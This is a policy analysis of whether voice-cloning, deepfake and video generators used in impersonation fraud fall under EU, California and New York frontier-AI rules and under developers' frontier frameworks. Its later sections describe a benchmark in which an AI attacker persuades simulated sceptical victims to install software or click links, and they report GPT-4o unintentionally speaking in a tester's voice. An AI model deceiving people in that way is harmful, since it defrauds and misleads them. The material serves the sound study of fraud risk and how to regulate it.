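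Lower costs matter most for frauds that take modest sums from many people, such as calls from a fake bank or police officer. They matter much less for a theft like the one from Arup, because a gang that expects to steal HK$200 million can afford a translator and several weeks of a skilled writer's time. A language model helps such a gang mainly if it makes the messages more convincing or removes the need for an accomplice who might talk.

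A mass-fraud gang that automates all its conversations still has to pay for adverts or phone numbers to reach people, and it still needs accounts to receive the money. OpenAI judged that a gang's way of reaching people, such as targeted adverts or bulk text messages, plays a significant part in its success however much AI it uses.

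## Which voice and video generators count as general-purpose or frontier models

The model behind ChatGPT plainly falls under the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, but a voice-cloning program is harder to classify. The EU, California and New York each have a legal test for which models they regulate, and all three depend on how many kinds of task a model can do and how much computation went into training it. Most voice-cloning and face-swapping programs fall short on both. The doubtful cases are mostly speech generators built on language models, and large video generators.

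### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must be able to build it into a variety of products. The Act excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

A company can't easily apply this definition to its own model, because the Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model should count as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate language (text or speech), images from text, or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition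 or multiplication.

The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It chose training compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it reflects both a model's size and the amount of training data. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

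The original proposal set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because several of its example models below 10²³ FLOP came from universities and non-profit groups, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

The Commission included speech because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. This reasoning fits a chatbot that talks, but a text-to-speech voice cloner only speaks words supplied by the user. The guidelines address this with an exception, under which a model that meets the rule of thumb but can competently do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose.

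One of the Commission's examples fits voice cloning almost exactly. A model trained specifically to generate speech from text, using 10²⁴ FLOP (ten times the threshold), is out of scope if that is all it can do competently. The guidelines treat models that only transcribe speech or generate music the same way.

The Commission also treats a model trained to make sound effects as narrow if sound effects are all it does well. Such a model can produce speech, but what it says doesn't stay consistent over even a brief conversation. This suggests that a speech generator that can hold a sensible conversation would be much harder to exclude than one that reads out a script.

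A model below 10²³ FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. This could matter for a small but capable chatbot. It would rarely matter for voice cloners, which tend to fall short on range of abilities rather than on compute.

None of the Commission's examples is a face swapper. The rule of thumb mentions images and video generated from text, whereas a face swapper starts from a photograph and someone else's video. The nearest examples are models that sharpen images or fill in their damaged parts, and the Commission excludes both as narrow even when they are trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Lip-syncing software would presumably be excluded as narrow too.

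A large text-to-video generator is more likely to qualify. The Commission considers that such models can produce visual material varied enough for many different tasks, although they usually have fewer uses than language models. An avatar generator that only animates portraits looks narrow, but a company could offer the same feature as part of a general video model, which would probably be in scope.

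General-purpose status brings few rules that bear on fraud. The provider, meaning the company or person that puts the model on the market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires the provider to test whether the model can imitate a real person. Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation, so someone who released a general-purpose voice model this way might need little more than the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

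### The higher lines for systemic risk and frontier models

The AI Act imposes heavier duties above a second compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

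A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

The European Commission can also place a model in this class even if it has not crossed the threshold. According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, it can do so for any general-purpose model whose abilities or impact match those of the leading ones. This power would not cover a small voice cloner that fraudsters used on a large scale, however much harm it did, because the narrow-task exception means the cloner would not count as a general-purpose model.

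California's compute threshold is ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set with more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material changes.

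All of these conditions have to hold, so even a voice generator trained with 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the law unless it were also general. California's definition depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do, while the EU's depends on what the model can do. A speech generator that unexpectedly proved good at many other tasks might therefore meet the EU's definition more easily than California's.

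CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that only "large" frontier developers must publish a frontier framework. Those making less than $500 million have a lighter reporting duty instead, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A start-up that sells cloned voices would have to publish a framework only if it trained a huge general model and also became a large business.

California's legislators knew that SB 53 would not cover every model. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces their finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Because the finding concerns catastrophic risk, it is weak evidence that they planned to regulate voice cloning later.

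New York has adopted nearly the same test. Its RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version follows California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027. New York also now identifies large frontier developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

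The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its tests for general-purpose models. The official text on EUR-Lex changes only one of the Act's existing definitions, that of "safety component", and adds two terms about company size. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide named after the amending law, lists eleven changes, and none concerns the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10²⁵ presumption. The amendments did not delay the duties that already applied to these models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

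The Commission's rule of thumb is also unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on July 30, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold. Either EU threshold could change. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

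Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules by evaluating models, restricting their availability and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a borderline model therefore has good reason to work out whether the rules cover it.

### How much computation a voice cloner takes

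The European Commission accepts two main ways of estimating training compute. A developer that knows what hardware it used can multiply the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved on average:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Suppose a company trains a voice cloner on eight A100 chips for a week. The A100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, with a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, the calculation is:

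8 × 604,800 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This amount is realistic for a voice cloner. F5-TTS, an open-weight cloner from 2024, was trained on eight A100 chips for a little over a week, according to its developers. The total is about 165 times below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models (10²³ FLOP) and 165,000 times below California's threshold for frontier models (10²⁶ FLOP). This assumes the chips run at 40% of full speed, but even at full speed the total would be 66 times below the EU threshold. At the assumed rate, the same eight chips would need more than three years to reach the EU threshold and more than 3,000 years to reach California's.

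The other method suits language models and the speech generators that resemble them. It needs only the number of parameters, *P*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

We can use this formula to estimate the compute needed to train on a much larger collection of speech. Qwen3-TTS was trained on more than five million hours, according to its developers, and the larger released version has about 1.7 billion parameters. At 15 audio tokens per second, one pass through five million hours is 270 billion tokens. For a model of that size, the speech training takes about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is still only about 1/36 of the EU line.

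The result depends on how the codec divides up the sound. Some codecs represent each moment with several tokens instead of one. If the model had to process 16 tokens separately for each moment, the total would rise to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. That would have exceeded the threshold the Commission originally proposed, but it is less than half the final threshold.

The Commission used several real models, without naming them, to choose its threshold. The table sets some of them beside the two voice cloners:

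| Model | Training compute | Position relative to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Voice cloner trained on eight A100 chips for a week | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 165 times below |
| 1.7-billion-parameter voice cloner trained on five million hours of speech | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 36 times below |
| Language model with 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10²² | Slightly below |
| Image generator with 1 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²³ | Almost on the line |
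| Language model with 1.54 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 times above |
| Language model with 1 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 times above |

The language models reached these totals because their developers trained them on trillions of tokens of text. The 1.54-billion-parameter model is slightly smaller than the larger voice cloner but was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 67 times as many. Five million hours of speech is a much smaller training set.

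The image generator used 200,000 hours of A100 time, compared with 1,344 hours for the eight-chip voice cloner. The image generator's total is so close to the threshold that its provider might not know whether the model exceeds it, since the Commission allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%. Video usually takes more computation than still images, so the large text-to-video generators have probably crossed the threshold, though their developers rarely publish the figures.

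### A speech generator that starts as a language model

A developer can avoid training a speech generator from nothing by starting with a language model and teaching it to produce audio tokens. Canopy Labs, a start-up, built its open-weight voice cloner Orpheus this way in 2025. It began with a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that has about 3 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

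6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Orpheus passes the compute part of the EU's rule of thumb only if Meta's training counts. Canopy Labs reported using over 100,000 hours of speech, and at 80 audio tokens per second, 100,000 hours is about 29 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens would take roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is below the threshold by a factor of almost 200.

The guidelines are not entirely clear about which figure to use. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they require a provider to include the compute used to train any weights it reused from an earlier model. The 10²³ threshold is based on compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which could mean every update that shaped the current parameters, including Meta's, or only the updates made by Canopy Labs.

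Whether a model counts as general-purpose also depends on who does the later training. If Meta had turned its own language model into a speech generator, the Commission would treat everything from the first large training run onward as the development of a single model, and the 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP would count. Similarly, DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines to mean that smaller variants of a general-purpose model are general-purpose too.

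The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third as much compute as the original training did. If the model stays the same size, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens, so Canopy Labs would have needed 3 trillion audio tokens. At 80 tokens per second, that is more than ten million hours of speech, or about twice the amount reported for Qwen3-TTS. The 29 billion tokens in the estimate are 0.3% of Meta's total.

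A voice cloner made from a text model would probably stay out of scope even if the Commission argued that compute is a misleading measure here. The Commission could point out that the one-third figure is only an indication, and that the conversion changes the model's capabilities a great deal even if the training takes little compute. But the conversion also narrows what the model is for, and a model that competently does nothing except generate speech is not general-purpose.

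The narrow-task exception will therefore exclude most of these models, regardless of whose training compute counts. The Commission's example of an excluded model is a hypothetical speech generator trained with six times as much compute as Orpheus, even when Meta's training is included in Orpheus's total.

A speech generator would look much more like a general-purpose model if it kept its earlier abilities and could also translate, answer questions and write a persuasive reply to a suspicious accountant. Its developer would then have more difficulty arguing that it isn't one. Those abilities would also make it more useful to a fraudster on a live call.

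The guidelines are also unclear about what happens when a developer narrows its own general-purpose model. The Commission regards all later versions as the same model, which suggests that the developer's duties continue. But it also holds that a model with only narrow abilities isn't general-purpose. None of its examples covers a case where both rules apply, so the question may not be settled until there is a dispute.

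### GPT-4o and the tester's voice

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a general-purpose model that turned out to be able to clone voices. It can take in and produce speech directly, without a separate text-to-speech program. OpenAI's system card for the model, a safety report from August 2024, describes rare cases during testing in which GPT-4o unintentionally replied in a voice resembling the user's. In one recording, the model interrupts its own answer by shouting "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

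A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o accidentally continued the user's side of the conversation instead of its own, and so spoke in the user's voice. Some voice cloners are designed to work in a similar way, by continuing a recording of someone's voice.

OpenAI dealt with this by restricting the model's output to a few preset voices, which it had made with actors. A second program checked whether the speech still matched the chosen voice, and the system stopped the reply if it didn't. OpenAI reported that this check caught every meaningful departure in its internal tests. The ability remained in the model, but ordinary users had no approved way to use it.

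OpenAI applied its frontier framework to GPT-4o. The framework then included persuasion as a hazard category, and OpenAI rated the model's ability to change people's opinions as low for voice and medium for text. OpenAI discussed voice imitation elsewhere in the system card and named impersonation fraud as a possible harm. It chose the preset voices and the output check without reference to a threshold in the framework.

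The new laws didn't apply at the time. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gives providers until August 2027 to make older models comply. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. GPT-4o is clearly general enough for both laws, but OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, so outsiders can't be certain which of the higher compute thresholds it would cross.

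GPT-4o is an exception to the usual division between voice cloners and general-purpose models. It is a capable chatbot that can also clone voices, so the EU's rules can apply to it. It is less useful for judging how far those rules limit fraud, because in 2024 a fraudster could clone a particular executive's voice more easily with dedicated software than by trying to trigger a rare fault in ChatGPT.

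### Voice and video products from frontier developers

Frontier developers also make speech and video generators designed to copy a voice or face. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which generates speech in a person's voice from text and a 15-second audio sample. OpenAI described it as a small model. The company gave access to a few partner companies, which had to get the original speaker's consent and agree not to impersonate anyone without permission. It held back a wider release because of the risk of misuse.

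These were product policies. OpenAI already had a frontier framework, but it didn't attribute its decision to a threshold in that framework. The EU's duties hadn't yet taken effect, and they probably wouldn't have applied to a model that only read text aloud in a cloned voice.

Google took a similar approach with Instant Custom Voice, a feature for business customers that it launched in 2025. The feature copies a voice from about ten seconds of speech. Google restricts it to approved customers and requires a recording of the speaker consenting to the copying. A fraudster might fake the recording, but would first have to pass as a legitimate business, and Google would know which account had made the voice.

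For a while, OpenAI treated the capacity of its specialised video generator, Sora, for impersonation as a matter for its frontier framework. In Sora's December 2024 system card, OpenAI found no evidence of significant risk in cyber offence, weapons or autonomy, partly because a video generator can't operate computers or make decisions. Under the framework's persuasion category, however, it mentioned impersonation and social engineering as possible risks and pointed to its safeguards against them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks.

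When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, the main protection against misuse of a person's likeness was a consent system built into the consumer app. Users who wanted to appear in videos made a short recording, which captured their face and voice and helped check that they were a real person. They then chose who else could use their likeness. This system worked only as long as people used OpenAI's app.

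EU law would treat Sora 2 differently from Voice Engine. A text-to-video model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and Sora 2 very probably exceeds that threshold, although OpenAI hasn't published its training compute. OpenAI would then have to provide documentation and a summary of the training data. It would have to assess systemic risks only if the model were also classified as posing systemic risk, and the ability to copy a face convincingly wouldn't be enough for that.

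### Open-weight speech models from large developers

A developer that releases a speech model's weights gives up most of the controls that OpenAI and Google relied on. In 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate the style of a two-second sample. It decided not to release the model or its code because of possible misuse. The first frontier frameworks appeared later that year, so Meta made this decision without one.

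Microsoft released its speech generator VibeVoice in August 2025. The smaller version was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model that has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. An unnamed model in the Commission's guidelines has the same figures, which implies that the base model took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, above the EU threshold for general-purpose models.

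That doesn't make VibeVoice a general-purpose model. Because Microsoft was modifying another company's model, the one-third test would apply, and Microsoft would have needed about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP of further training to meet it. Even if it had, the narrow-task exception would probably exclude VibeVoice because it mainly turns scripts into speech. Microsoft wrote its frontier framework for its most capable models, which don't include a speech generator with a small language model inside.

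Within weeks, Microsoft took the VibeVoice code offline, saying that people had used the tool in ways that didn't match its intended purpose. This was a product decision like those of OpenAI and Google, but people had already downloaded the model, and Microsoft couldn't switch off their copies.

An open-weight voice cloner may be subject to few rules even when a major AI company makes it, as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS shows. Alibaba was not among the twelve companies with frontier frameworks in METR's 2025 survey. If generating speech is the only thing the model does competently, the EU's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to it. It is also far too small to be covered by the laws in California and New York. Only its licence would remain, and a fraudster who has downloaded the weights can ignore that.

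## Which harms frontier frameworks are built to cover

A framework can apply to a model without covering every harm the model could cause. For example, OpenAI assessed GPT-4o under its frontier framework but dealt with the model's voice cloning separately. Developers mostly reserve their frameworks for a few kinds of extreme harm, and impersonation fraud meets only some of the usual conditions for inclusion.

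### Four features of a suitable risk

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

1. Heightened marginal risk. The frontier model increases the danger and isn't just about as effective as existing tools, such as search engines.
2. Severity and scale. The result could be severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars.
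3. Credibility. There is a believable route from the model to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
4. Speed and irreversibility. The harm could be immediate or impossible to undo, with too little warning for developers to react.

Many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks. The Forum presents frameworks as an extra layer for the few risks that ordinary risk management may not handle and whose possible harm could justify holding back a model. Governments make similar distinctions. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

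Impersonation fraud partly meets the credibility condition, because thieves have already used cloned voices and deepfakes. A route to extreme harm is more speculative, but it might involve a model running thousands of frauds at once, from choosing victims to laundering the money. This route could qualify, because the Forum accepts unlikely routes if the harm would be catastrophic.

The condition on speed fits a single theft better than fraud as a whole. The Arup employee sent all the money within a week, and a bank often can't recover a transfer once thieves have moved it on. But the total harm from fraud builds over months and years, and each case gives banks, police and developers some warning about the next.

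Severity is a clearer obstacle. Fideuram's loss of €95 million, or roughly $110 million, appears to be the largest single theft publicly linked to a cloned voice or deepfake. The Forum's "tens of billions" could reasonably mean no less than $20 billion, and the theft is about 0.5% of that. It is also about a ninth of the threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss "arising from a single incident", according to the text on ETO AGORA. However, the Forum's figure isn't limited to one incident, and the FBI put reported losses from all online crime in 2025 at $20.9 billion, so fraud could reach the Forum's scale in aggregate. But impersonation accounts for only part of the FBI's total, and AI for an unknown share of that part.

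SB 53's list of catastrophic incidents includes one kind of fraud, "theft by false pretense", or obtaining property by deception, but only if a frontier model commits it with no meaningful human oversight. The thefts in the New York indictment wouldn't meet this condition even if the group had stolen enough to qualify, because prosecutors say a man played the lawyers using a handwritten script.

The law also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. This would probably exclude thefts in which a chatbot only corrected the grammar in the thief's emails. A model that, without supervision, took $1,001 from each of a million people would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the thefts were a single incident.

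### What a frontier model adds to cheap voice cloners

The strongest reason to leave impersonation fraud out of a framework is that a frontier model may have little marginal risk. If *T* is the set of tools already available, *m* is the new model and *D* is the expected damage, the marginal risk is:

*D*(*T* + *m*) − *D*(*T*)

Suppose a developer discovers that its new chatbot can clone a voice from a short sample. Fraudsters already have convincing commercial cloning services and free models that run on a laptop. A fraudster who couldn't use the chatbot would use one of these, so the risk is nearly the same with or without the chatbot. The marginal risk is therefore close to zero, even if the chatbot can imitate an executive well.

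For a developer deciding whether to release that chatbot, this is a good argument, because holding the model back would deprive honest users and barely inconvenience fraudsters. But the argument depends on the alternatives being about as good and as easy to use. The Forum considers risk heightened when a model gives unskilled people an ability that once required expertise or large resources. Voice cloning already takes little skill, so a new model would have to be much more convincing, or much better on a live call, to make a large difference.

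The argument is weaker when a model can also handle the conversation, which a voice cloner can't do alone. The alternatives are a human caller or an open-weight language model connected to a cloner. Mai and colleagues' results suggest that older language models are good enough for the writing, but a more capable model could add more on a live call.

### How fraud can grow when no single model adds much

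Models can cause serious harm together even if each has a marginal risk near zero. In a hypothetical example, impersonators steal $100 million a year without voice cloning and $160 million if they have at least one of three equally good cloners. When all three are available, removing one would not reduce theft, so each has a marginal risk of zero, but removing all three would prevent $60 million of theft a year.

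The order of release also affects marginal risk. The first cloner added the entire $60 million, so its developer would have found a high marginal risk if it had assessed it. The developers of the other two could treat the first as part of the baseline. The Forum warns that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone else in this way.

Small increases can also accumulate, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose developers agree to restrict any model that would raise fraud losses by more than 10% from their current level. If ten companies then release models that each raise losses by 5%, no model breaks the rule, but losses end up 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

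With a fixed baseline, the companies would measure losses against the level before the first release, and the second model would break the rule because it would bring the total increase to 10.25%. The Forum points out that this approach also has drawbacks. A careful company might have to restrict a model while its rivals sell something similar without restrictions. Fraud could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make an old baseline misleading.

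In June 2025, the Forum found that its members used different baselines. Microsoft compared a model with available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asked what a model added to existing tools and public research. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similar system without comparable protections, as long as the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

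Anthropic, by contrast, used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk without safeguards. Its framework does not cover fraud, but if the same baseline were applied to voice cloning, the spread of free cloning tools since 2023 would count as an increase in risk, whereas Microsoft's approach would treat those tools as part of the background.

### Meta's category for scams

Fraud is not on the Forum's list of consensus risks, but Meta, a Forum member, includes it. Its first framework (Meta, 2025) listed three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, the third of which was "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams".

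Meta had in mind an AI system that ran a scam such as romance-baiting from start to finish. It would build the victim's trust, evade platforms' defences, coordinate accounts across several platforms and move the money, all for much less than criminals pay for such services on the black market. Meta's framework includes only risks that meet four criteria much like the Forum's, so the company must have thought that fraud could become catastrophic and that its effects could be immediate or impossible to remedy.

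The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026. It keeps the category but changes most of the details:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from large-scale fraud, extortion and scams |
| What the AI automates | A whole scam | One or more parts of a scam, with impersonation named as an example |
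| Comparison used to decide whether a harm is new | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| "High" threshold | The model gives significant help with the scenario | The model could substantially contribute to the scenario |
| Response to "high" risk | Do not release | Release with safeguards |
| Response to "critical" risk | Stop development | Continue development with safeguards |

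In 2025, a model was "critical" only if it "uniquely" enabled the scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model. This test is very hard to meet for fraud, because people in scam compounds already do the same work. A model could meet it only by making the work far cheaper.

Meta now relies mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This makes it easier for a model to reach a threshold. The response to reaching one looks milder, but the difference may be smaller than the labels suggest, because under the 2025 version Meta also had to reduce a high risk to a moderate one and could release moderate-risk models. Neither version gives a dollar figure for the losses that count.

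The new comparison affects chatbots and voice cloners differently. In 2025, the existence of ChatGPT counted against treating AI-written scams as a new harm. Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so a scam can count as new even if rival chatbots already make it possible. Specialised voice cloners are not general-purpose AI, so they still count as existing tools. If a Meta model cloned voices no better than free software does, Meta could still conclude that the model added little.

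Meta's examples of dangerous abilities are also not closely related to voice cloning. One is moving stolen money through chains of accounts while avoiding money-laundering controls, and the other is running tens of thousands of realistic accounts that get past verification. A face swap might help with verification, but Meta doesn't mention copying the voice of someone the victim knows.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a test for this category, using a benchmark that Charlemagne Labs developed. In 852 text conversations, an AI attacker tried to persuade a deliberately sceptical simulated victim to do something risky, such as install software or click a link. Another language model rated how believable and consistent the attacker was and how long it kept up a plausible conversation. The benchmark combines these ratings into a skill score from 0 to 100, which is not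 the percentage of victims the model would fool. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The test provides little evidence about impersonation fraud. It had no audio or video, and the benchmark measures how well a model can invent justifications without making claims that someone could prove false. A fraudster who poses as a victim's boss has to make a claim that can be proved false. Meta acknowledges that conversational skill is not the most direct limit on the scale of fraud today, and says it added the test because it had no other coverage of long manipulative conversations.

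### Whether "harmful manipulation" includes deceiving one employee

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety rules apply only to models with systemic risk, and specify four dangers that companies must assess, none of which is fraud. The closest is "harmful manipulation", which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

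Much of this fits the Arup theft. The thieves chose their victim carefully and deceived him without his noticing. But he was probably not a "high-stakes decision-maker". The stakes were high, since he could transfer HK$200 million, but he thought he was carrying out someone else's decision. The code's glossary does not define the phrase, but the definition that contains it also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which suggests political leaders and senior officials more than accounts staff.

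Paolo Molesini's case fits the wording better, because he chaired a bank and ordered the transfers himself. A gang that used AI to call thousands of grandparents might also qualify, because the victims could together count as a large population even though each was deceived separately.

Under the code, a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The first condition has much the same effect as the marginal-risk test. A small program can clone a finance director's voice, so that danger is not specific to advanced models. Running thousands of convincing conversations without human help might be specific to them, if smaller models could not do it equally well.

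The independent experts who led the drafting took a similarly narrow view. They expected the safety rules to apply to only about five to fifteen companies and urged the Commission to enforce them only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

Companies that sign the code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. The examples they must consider include threats to economic security and illegal or false content. A company could therefore decide that its model posed a systemic risk of large-scale fraud, even if "harmful manipulation" did not cover it. A single theft like Arup's, however, would probably not have a significant impact on the whole EU market.

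Signatories are still discussing what harmful manipulation means in practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce considered scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. The summary describes the danger as AI systems influencing their users. In impersonation fraud, however, the fraudster uses the AI system, and the victim may never knowingly use one.

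## Can a hazard category for general-purpose models capture this risk?

Suppose every developer with a frontier framework added impersonation fraud to its hazard categories. A sceptic could argue that this would still miss most of the danger, for four reasons:

1. The imitation is what makes these frauds succeed.
2. Specialised generators produce most of the imitations.
3. Those generators fall outside the models that frontier frameworks and laws cover.
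4. A hazard category constrains only covered models.

If all four claims are true, the new hazard category would do little to reduce the risk. Each claim is open to a fair objection, but the objections support the case for the category less than they first seem to.

### Whether the imitation makes the fraud succeed

A thief with a perfect copy of a finance director's voice still needs a reason for the payment and a company that will pay because of a phone call. The Arup employee made 15 transfers before he checked with head office. If the company had required him to call a known number before the first transfer, the thieves would probably have got nothing. A copied voice also isn't always necessary. The automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues built used stock voices, and about half of the participants still gave it sensitive information.

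A theft can have several necessary causes. The Arup employee doubted the first message and paid only after the meeting, so the pretext alone apparently hadn't convinced him. The fake colleagues and the lack of a callback both allowed the theft to happen, and removing either might have prevented it. This supports a weaker claim about imitation, that in some frauds, including some of the largest, the thieves probably couldn't have succeeded without it.

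Rejecting the claim would do little to support the hazard category. If weak payment checks matter most, companies and banks would need to fix them, not AI developers. If the pretext matters most, language models become more relevant, but people invented good pretexts long before ChatGPT, and small open-weight models can write them now. A frontier model seems most likely to add something when a gang has to keep up long conversations with many victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which drew on interviews with 145 insiders, studied such conversations, but in romance-baiting rather than impersonation fraud.

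### Whether specialised generators produce the imitations

Nobody has counted how often each tool is used to produce the fakes, and public records seldom name the tool. The belief that fraudsters mostly use specialised generators is based on which tools are cheap, available and good enough, and on a few cases in which police identified the kind of software.

General-purpose models are also starting to do what voice-cloning and deepfake tools do. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a branch of the Gemini family that generates video from text, images, audio and other video. Users can edit the result by describing changes, and can create an avatar that looks and sounds like them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, the first model in this branch can also change what people say in an existing video, which could make a recorded executive appear to give new payment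 instructions. Google is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it safely.

*Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars* (Hale, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google's business customers could now use avatars with live faces, which are meant to make online support bots seem more human. Not every company has stopped its tools from depicting real people. Just Security cites news reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children.

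These examples show what general-purpose models can do, but not which tools fraudsters use. A thief who can run a free voice cloner on a laptop has little reason to get around Google's restrictions, and the reports about Grok concern sexual abuse, not fraudulent calls. Specialised generators probably do produce most of the imitations today, though the evidence is limited.

If people switched to general-purpose models for voice cloning and deepfakes, a hazard category would become more useful, because the developers bound by it would control the tools that make the fakes. But fraudsters would have to switch too. Copies of today's voice cloners will keep working, and fraudsters will need something better only if victims or detection software become much harder to fool.

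### Whether those generators fall outside the covered models

Frontier rules differ in which models they cover. The EU's rule of thumb for general-purpose models starts at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York, and it can include large text-to-video generators. Anyone who looks only at the American laws will therefore underestimate how many models some frontier rules cover.

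However, the wider EU scope mostly adds paperwork, and it still excludes ordinary voice cloners because they do only one job. A video generator could be in scope without its provider having any legal duty to test whether it can imitate a finance director.

Compute is a poor way to identify dangerous voice cloners, even if lawmakers lower the thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the property that warrants scrutiny and what regulators can measure. For voice cloning, that property is how convincingly a model copies a person, and a model trained on eight chips for a week can do that well. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless models.

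The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to frontier rules that cover too many models. It argues that broad coverage imposes audits and reports on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and makes rules meant to be exceptional less targeted. It also accepts that covering too few models leaves out potentially risky systems. Its criticism concerns frontier rules in general, not voice cloners, but the objection to broad coverage applies to them with some force, because the rules' duties are designed for companies with large safety teams and many voice cloners come from small companies.

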